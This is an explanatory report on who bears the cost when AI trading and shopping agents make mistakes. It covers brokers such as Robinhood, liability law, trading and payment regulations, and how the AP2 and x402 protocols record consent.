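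The broker or trading platform could stop a $50 bid for a $5 token with a simple comparison before the order goes through. But it doesn't know what the principal wanted, and some people choose to pay unusual prices. If brokers had to refund every mistake, customers could keep their winning trades and call the losing ones errors. Good records would reduce this problem. Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, although the company's terms leave the loss with the customer. As LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out, such terms don't settle what regulators may require of the broker.

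The agent's developer can often prevent a mistake for every customer at once. Suppose the decimal error happens 100 times a year, for a total loss of $4.5 million, and a fix costs $1 million. The fix is worthwhile, but the developer may have little financial reason to pay for it. Goryachev cites an insurance industry report that standard contracts with AI vendors cap damages at 12 months of fees. For customers who pay $20 a month, the cap is $240 each, so the developer would owe at most $24,000 for all 100 mistakes.

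However, a company that supplies a general-purpose model may not know that someone has connected it to a wallet. The principal could easily have prevented the loss with ordinary code that rejected any price above $6. Making developers fully liable might also lead them to raise prices even for careful customers or stop offering trading agents.

US courts have not settled how far a developer is responsible for an agent's actions. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order restricting Perplexity's shopping agent from using Amazon's website. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges, who found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. They described the agent as "a tool, not a person" and held that the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers. The ruling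 seems to favour developers, but it concerned an anti-hacking law, and the judges explicitly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other contexts, including tort, the law of civil wrongs. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026).

Wu suggests that responsibility should depend on whom the agent was acting for. An agent that misplaces a decimal point is still acting for the customer, so under this test the customer bears the $45,000 cost. The developer would have a weaker case if its agent had picked an expensive seller because that seller paid the developer a commission.

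Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that a court might also treat the company that provides the software as the customer's legal agent, and therefore hold the company liable when it exceeds its authority. A customer who learns of the mistake and accepts the purchase anyway could lose this claim. For example, someone who discovers the $50 price and keeps the tokens, hoping they will rise in price, may have approved the trade after the fact.

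Unlike the other possible payers, the counterparty has gained the $45,000 that the principal lost. Returning the money would leave the seller no worse off than before the trade, unless the seller has already relied on it. The principal's case is also stronger than that of the buyers in Quoine, since the agent offered a price that nobody intended. A human seller who saw the $50 bid and knew the market price would probably have realised that it was unintended. But if the seller's program just accepts the highest bid, it is hard to show, under the majority's reasoning, that anyone knew. Protecting sellers also makes sense in less obvious cases, because they need to know when a sale is final, and a bid of ten times the usual price for a rare collectible may come from a buyer who knows something the seller doesn't.

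An insurer could spread the loss among many customers. The best-known US protection for brokerage accounts is the Securities Investor Protection Corporation. According to Finder, it replaces up to $500,000 of missing assets when a brokerage fails, but doesn't cover trades that a customer didn't intend.

Private insurance could work if mistakes were unrelated. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 0.1% chance per year of losing $45,000. The insurer should expect about 10 claims a year, totaling $450,000, or $45 per customer before its own costs. But if all customers use the same model and one faulty update causes the mistake in every account, the claims would total $450 million. Customers with insurance may also take less care. An insurer would therefore have good reason to cap its total payout and to cover only agents with a hard limit on the price they can pay.

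## What do regulators, brokers and payment systems require?

A broker's customer agreement can make the customer responsible for an agent's losses, but it can't remove the broker's duties to regulators, which mostly concern limits, testing and supervision. None of the main US and EU trading rules requires a person to approve each order, so whether someone does usually depends on the broker's settings and the customer's choices.

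### Robinhood's agents

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026. These agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes as an open standard that lets an AI act in outside services as well as answer questions. In September, the company announced agents built into its own app, which take plain instructions such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, but the company's announcement, Robinhood (2026), described the agents as coming soon to eligible US customers.

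Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, according to The Information, and more than 150,000 by late September. Finder, a comparison site, gives a later figure of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trading. The accounts held over $250 million by late October, according to a Chinese-language transcript of the company's results call in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,250 per customer and about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform.

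Roberts also wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood itself says that agents use its tools that often, and the tools include ones for looking up prices and account balances. These uses can't all be trades, because a single day of trades averaging $53 would then account for the entire $1.6 billion.

### Which controls does the customer get?

On Robinhood, an agent can trade only with money in a separate account that the customer opens for it. The customer gets a notification after every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. In its May announcement, Robinhood (2026) also introduced a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit that only the customer can change and an option to approve each purchase.

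At Robinhood's May launch, agents could trade without the customer approving each transaction, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026). The built-in agents now ask for approval of every trade by default, but customers can turn this off. Customers can also limit how much an agent trades at a time. Those who connect an outside agent may have less control, since Robinhood is still rolling out approvals for them, according to Finder.

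The separate account protects a customer's money better than their information. Finder notes that an outside agent can read account numbers, holdings and order histories across all of a customer's Robinhood accounts, and that this data then passes to the AI company. Someone who tricks the agent might learn about savings the agent cannot spend.

Robinhood required employees to accept an *AI Agent Agreement* before testing its built-in agent. The agreement covers a pre-release version, so the customer terms may differ. Testers could set up automations that ran as often as every minute, or 390 times in a normal trading day, which is too often for anyone to review each trade carefully. Turning the agent off prevented new orders but did not cancel those Robinhood had already received. The agreement also allowed for trading with borrowed money, in which case a tester could lose more than the original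 deposit.

### Robinhood's view of its role

Robinhood says it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents. According to its support page, *Trading with your agent*, customers are responsible for checking that an agent works as intended. Roberts reports that the company does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice and compares an agent's suggestions to those from the internet or a friend.

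Regulation Best Interest, a US rule, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. The rule wouldn't apply to a tip from a friend. It is reasonable to compare an agent's suggestions to such a tip if the customer connects an outside agent that Robinhood had no part in making. The comparison is weaker for the built-in agents, because Robinhood chooses which models to offer and supplies the tools and the interface. The company could reply that another firm's model writes the suggestions and that the customer sets the strategy. A regulator would have to decide whether the suggestions still count as Robinhood's recommendations.

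According to LexBlog, Robinhood's terms suggest that customers are responsible even for an agent's civil, regulatory or criminal violations. The employee agreement explicitly made testers fully responsible for market manipulation, whether or not they intended it. US law usually requires proof of intent to establish manipulation, so it is unclear how a regulator would treat a customer whose agent placed and cancelled orders in a way that misled other traders.

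### Other brokers

Webull, like Robinhood, lets customers use an outside agent. Finder reports that Webull's service covers more kinds of asset, including futures, and is open to all its US clients. Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps. SoFi's Composer carries out predefined strategies that the customer has reviewed, so the customer approves the strategy instead of each trade.

Most of these products are less than a year old. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) dates the start of Public's rollout to 31 March, Coinbase's launch to 11 June and SoFi's to late June.

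### What the existing rules demand

Three sets of rules written before these products appeared cover some of the same activities.

| Rules | Who must comply | Main demands | Must a person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5) | Brokers with access to a US securities exchange or similar trading system | Automatic checks before an order reaches the market | No |
| EU algorithmic trading rules (MiFID II) | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Testing, pre-trade limits and a kill switch | Yes for putting an algorithm into use, no for ordinary trades |
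| US quality-control rule for AVMs | Mortgage lenders and firms that turn mortgages into securities | Reliable estimates and random testing | No |

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. A broker's systems must block an order before it reaches the market if the order would take a customer past a preset credit limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must normally have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it can't rely on a customer's agent to check itself. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital.

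Suppose a customer's agent has $10,000 and a share trades at $50. The checks should stop a $1 million order or a bid of $500 a share. But if the agent estimates that the share is worth $60 when it is really worth $45, and spends the whole $10,000 at the market price, the order will pass and the customer will overpay by $1,000. The rule is meant to protect the market and the broker from obviously wrong orders, not to test a customer's valuation.

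The rule also covers only securities. Houses, second-hand goods and prediction contracts that aren't securities fall outside it, as do many crypto tokens.

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human intervention. An agent built on a language model can meet this definition, just as a program with fixed rules can.

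A technical regulation under MiFID II, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, sets out what firms have to do:

- **Before use**, the firm tests the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. A person chosen by senior management must authorise its use, and must do so again before any substantial update.
- **Before each order**, automatic controls check its price, value and volume, and limit how many messages the firm sends to the exchange.
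- **During trading**, staff monitor orders in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them.
- **In an emergency**, a kill switch must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

The regulation also requires a limit on how many times a strategy can run before the system switches itself off. A designated staff member must then turn it back on. This limit would be useful for an automation that runs every minute, because it stops a repeating error even if each order looks normal.

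EU rules require a person to approve an individual trade only when the firm wants to send an order that its own controls have blocked. The firm can do this only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. The UK kept similar rules when it left the EU, and they applied to Citigroup's London desk when a trader mistakenly created a $444 billion order in 2022.

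These duties fall on investment firms. A private investor whose own agent trades through a broker normally doesn't have to test the agent or give it a kill switch. A broker that offers a built-in agent may have to do both, since its own system then helps decide what to buy and when.

The requirement to authorise substantial updates is also harder to apply to language models. If an AI company replaces the model behind an agent, the agent may trade differently even if the broker's own code stays the same. A cautious firm would treat a new model as a substantial update and test the agent again.

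A quality-control rule from six US agencies, including the Federal Reserve, took effect on 1 October 2025 for automated valuation models (AVMs), which estimate what homes are worth. It covers lenders that use an AVM to value a borrower's main home for a mortgage decision, and firms that use one when turning such mortgages into securities. Both must have policies that ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulated data, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, require random sample testing and comply with laws against discrimination.

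The rule doesn't apply to an iBuyer's offers, because an offer to buy a house is not a mortgage decision. If the iBuyer later sells the house to a family that takes out a mortgage, the rule covers the lender's automated valuation model but not the one that set the iBuyer's offer. Zillow Offers could therefore have bought the same homes at the same prices under this rule.

The rule sets no maximum error, even for lenders. Each lender decides how to achieve a high level of confidence. The lender's random tests may also miss an error common to similar estimates if those estimates have already influenced the sale prices used for comparison.

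### FINRA's guidance for 2026

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, added a discussion of AI agents to its guidance for 2026. FINRA's *GenAI* warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, mishandle sensitive data or pursue badly designed goals, and that their reasoning may be hard to trace through many steps.

FINRA suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent and how to record and restrict its actions. For generative AI in general, it suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when. These records would help establish whether a customer asked for a bad trade or the agent misunderstood the request, especially if the model has since changed.

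None of these suggestions is a new requirement. Existing rules still apply, including Rule 3110, which requires a broker to have a reasonably designed system for supervising its business. In the blog post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, includes trade-execution agents among the types that firms are beginning to explore, and says that the post creates no new requirements. Ruppert points out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes.

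The guidance is written for brokers that use AI in their own business. FINRA reports that they most often use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. It is much less clear what a broker must supervise when the agent belongs to a customer. Robinhood says it doesn't supervise agents. Saying so doesn't remove its duty to supervise its own business, but that duty may not cover a customer's choice of agent.

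### The House letter

On 23 June 2026, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about agents on brokerage platforms. They asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. Finder describes the letter as a request for information that could lead to new rules, rather than an accusation of wrongdoing.

The lawmakers worried that brokers could avoid normal investor protections by describing agents as third-party tools. They also said that agents trained on similar data might make the same trades and increase volatility. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that they also asked how AI developers would be held accountable. The letter came three months before Robinhood announced its built-in agents, which can less convincingly be called "third-party".

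The letter urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest. Under that proposal, a firm that used predictive technology to guide investors would have had to eliminate or neutralise conflicts that put its interests ahead of theirs. For example, a broker paid per trade profits when its agent trades more often, even if the extra trades lose money for the customer. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

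The SEC doesn't appear to have published a reply to the letter. Finder's guide to Robinhood's service covers the September launch but still mentions only the deadline.

### Guidance elsewhere

Most other regulators also rely on existing duties. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, said in a May 2024 statement on retail investment services that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has said it doesn't plan new rules for AI. It relies partly on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

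The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not trading, so an agent that buys shares isn't subject to the requirement just because it trades.

A November 2024 circular from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission treats using generative AI to provide investment recommendations, advice or research to clients as high-risk. A licensed firm that uses a language model for these must have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. A firm's built-in agent that recommends shares on its own at any hour would have difficulty meeting this requirement. The circular governs what licensed firms provide, so it doesn't stop customers from consulting their own agents.

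The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, proposed guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly cover AI agents. Financial institutions would match their controls, including human oversight, to the risk of each use. A firm could then check a $50 order less closely than a $50,000 one.

### How payment systems record consent

When an agent buys goods, the seller and the bank need to know that the customer authorised the payment. Robinhood's virtual card provides basic evidence, because the customer chose to give the agent a card with a spending limit. But the limit doesn't show what the customer wanted to buy.

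Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records more. Its main documents are called mandates, which carry digital signatures. In the version that Google announced in September 2025, the process depends on whether the user is present at the time of purchase. Suppose a user wants a particular second-hand camera and is present throughout:

1. The user tells the agent which camera to find and how much to spend.
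2. The agent finds one for $400. The seller prepares a cart that states the item, price and delivery terms, and signs it to commit to those terms.
3. The user reviews the cart on a trusted device and signs it. The result is a Cart Mandate, which covers this exact purchase.
4. A separate Payment Mandate tells the bank or card network that an agent was involved and that the user was present.

If the user will be absent at the time of purchase, they must sign an Intent Mandate in advance. It describes the camera and sets conditions, such as a maximum price of $450 and an expiry date. It also includes the agent's summary of the request, so the user can correct any misunderstanding before signing. When a matching camera appears, the agent can buy it without asking again, though the seller can still ask the user to confirm if unsure whether the item fits the request. The bank learns from the Payment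 Mandate that the user was absent and can consider this when deciding whether to allow the payment.

EU payment law comes closer than the trading rules to requiring approval of each transaction. Under the revised Payment Services Directive, a customer who pays online normally has to confirm their identity in a way tied to a specific amount and payee. A customer who signs a Cart Mandate knows both, but an Intent Mandate may fix neither because the agent hasn't yet found a seller. Exemptions include payments of up to €30 within a cumulative limit and payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted. An agent that buys a €400 camera from a new seller overnight would generally need another legal route, such as a payment that the seller initiates under an agreement the customer authenticated earlier.

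### Payments without a mandate

x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in 2025, is for fast payments between programs. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a response code that web servers had rarely used. Suppose an agent requests a price report from a website. The site replies with the code, a price and an address for the payment. The agent's wallet signs a transfer for that amount and the agent repeats the request. The site checks the signature, collects the payment on a blockchain and sends the report.

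In a typical x402 payment, the signature covers the payer, the recipient, the amount and the period in which the transfer is valid. It proves that a person or program with the wallet's key authorised the transfer. Unlike an AP2 mandate, it doesn't record what a person asked for or whether anyone approved the purchase.

This makes sense for very small payments. If a report costs a tenth of a cent, an agent can buy 1,000 of them for $1, and asking a person to approve each one would cost far more than the reports. But a faulty agent that makes 100 requests a second at 1 cent each spends $3,600 an hour, and the blockchain can't reverse the payments. The wallet therefore needs a hard limit on total spending. Google and Coinbase also developed an extension that lets agents use x402 for payments under AP2.

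### What a signed mandate proves

A digital signature depends on the exact text of the mandate and on a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes the maximum price from $450 to $4,500 after the user signs, the check fails. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that someone signed these terms with the user's key and that nobody has altered them since.

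The signature is weaker evidence of what the user wanted. Someone else may have used an unlocked phone, or the user may have signed without reading. If the agent wrote $4,500 by mistake and the user didn't notice, the signature is evidence of consent to the wrong limit, which could make it harder for the user to recover the money than if there were no mandate.

The seller and the bank can use the signed records to check whether a purchase was authorised:

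price ≤ maximum price, date ≤ expiry date, and item matches description

A profitable purchase has to meet a different condition:

price + costs < resale value

The mandate can't contain the resale value, because nobody knows it yet. Suppose the agent estimates that the $400 camera is worth $500, but it will resell for only $280 because its shutter is faulty. The purchase satisfies the mandate and loses $120 before costs. Adding the agent's estimate to the mandate would prove only that the agent had estimated $500. A signed cart that described the shutter as working would be more useful, because it would give the buyer evidence for a claim against the seller.

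The maximum price limits the loss on a single camera to $450 plus costs if software outside the agent's control enforces it. It doesn't limit the total loss if the agent can use the same mandate repeatedly, so the mandate also needs a cumulative limit.
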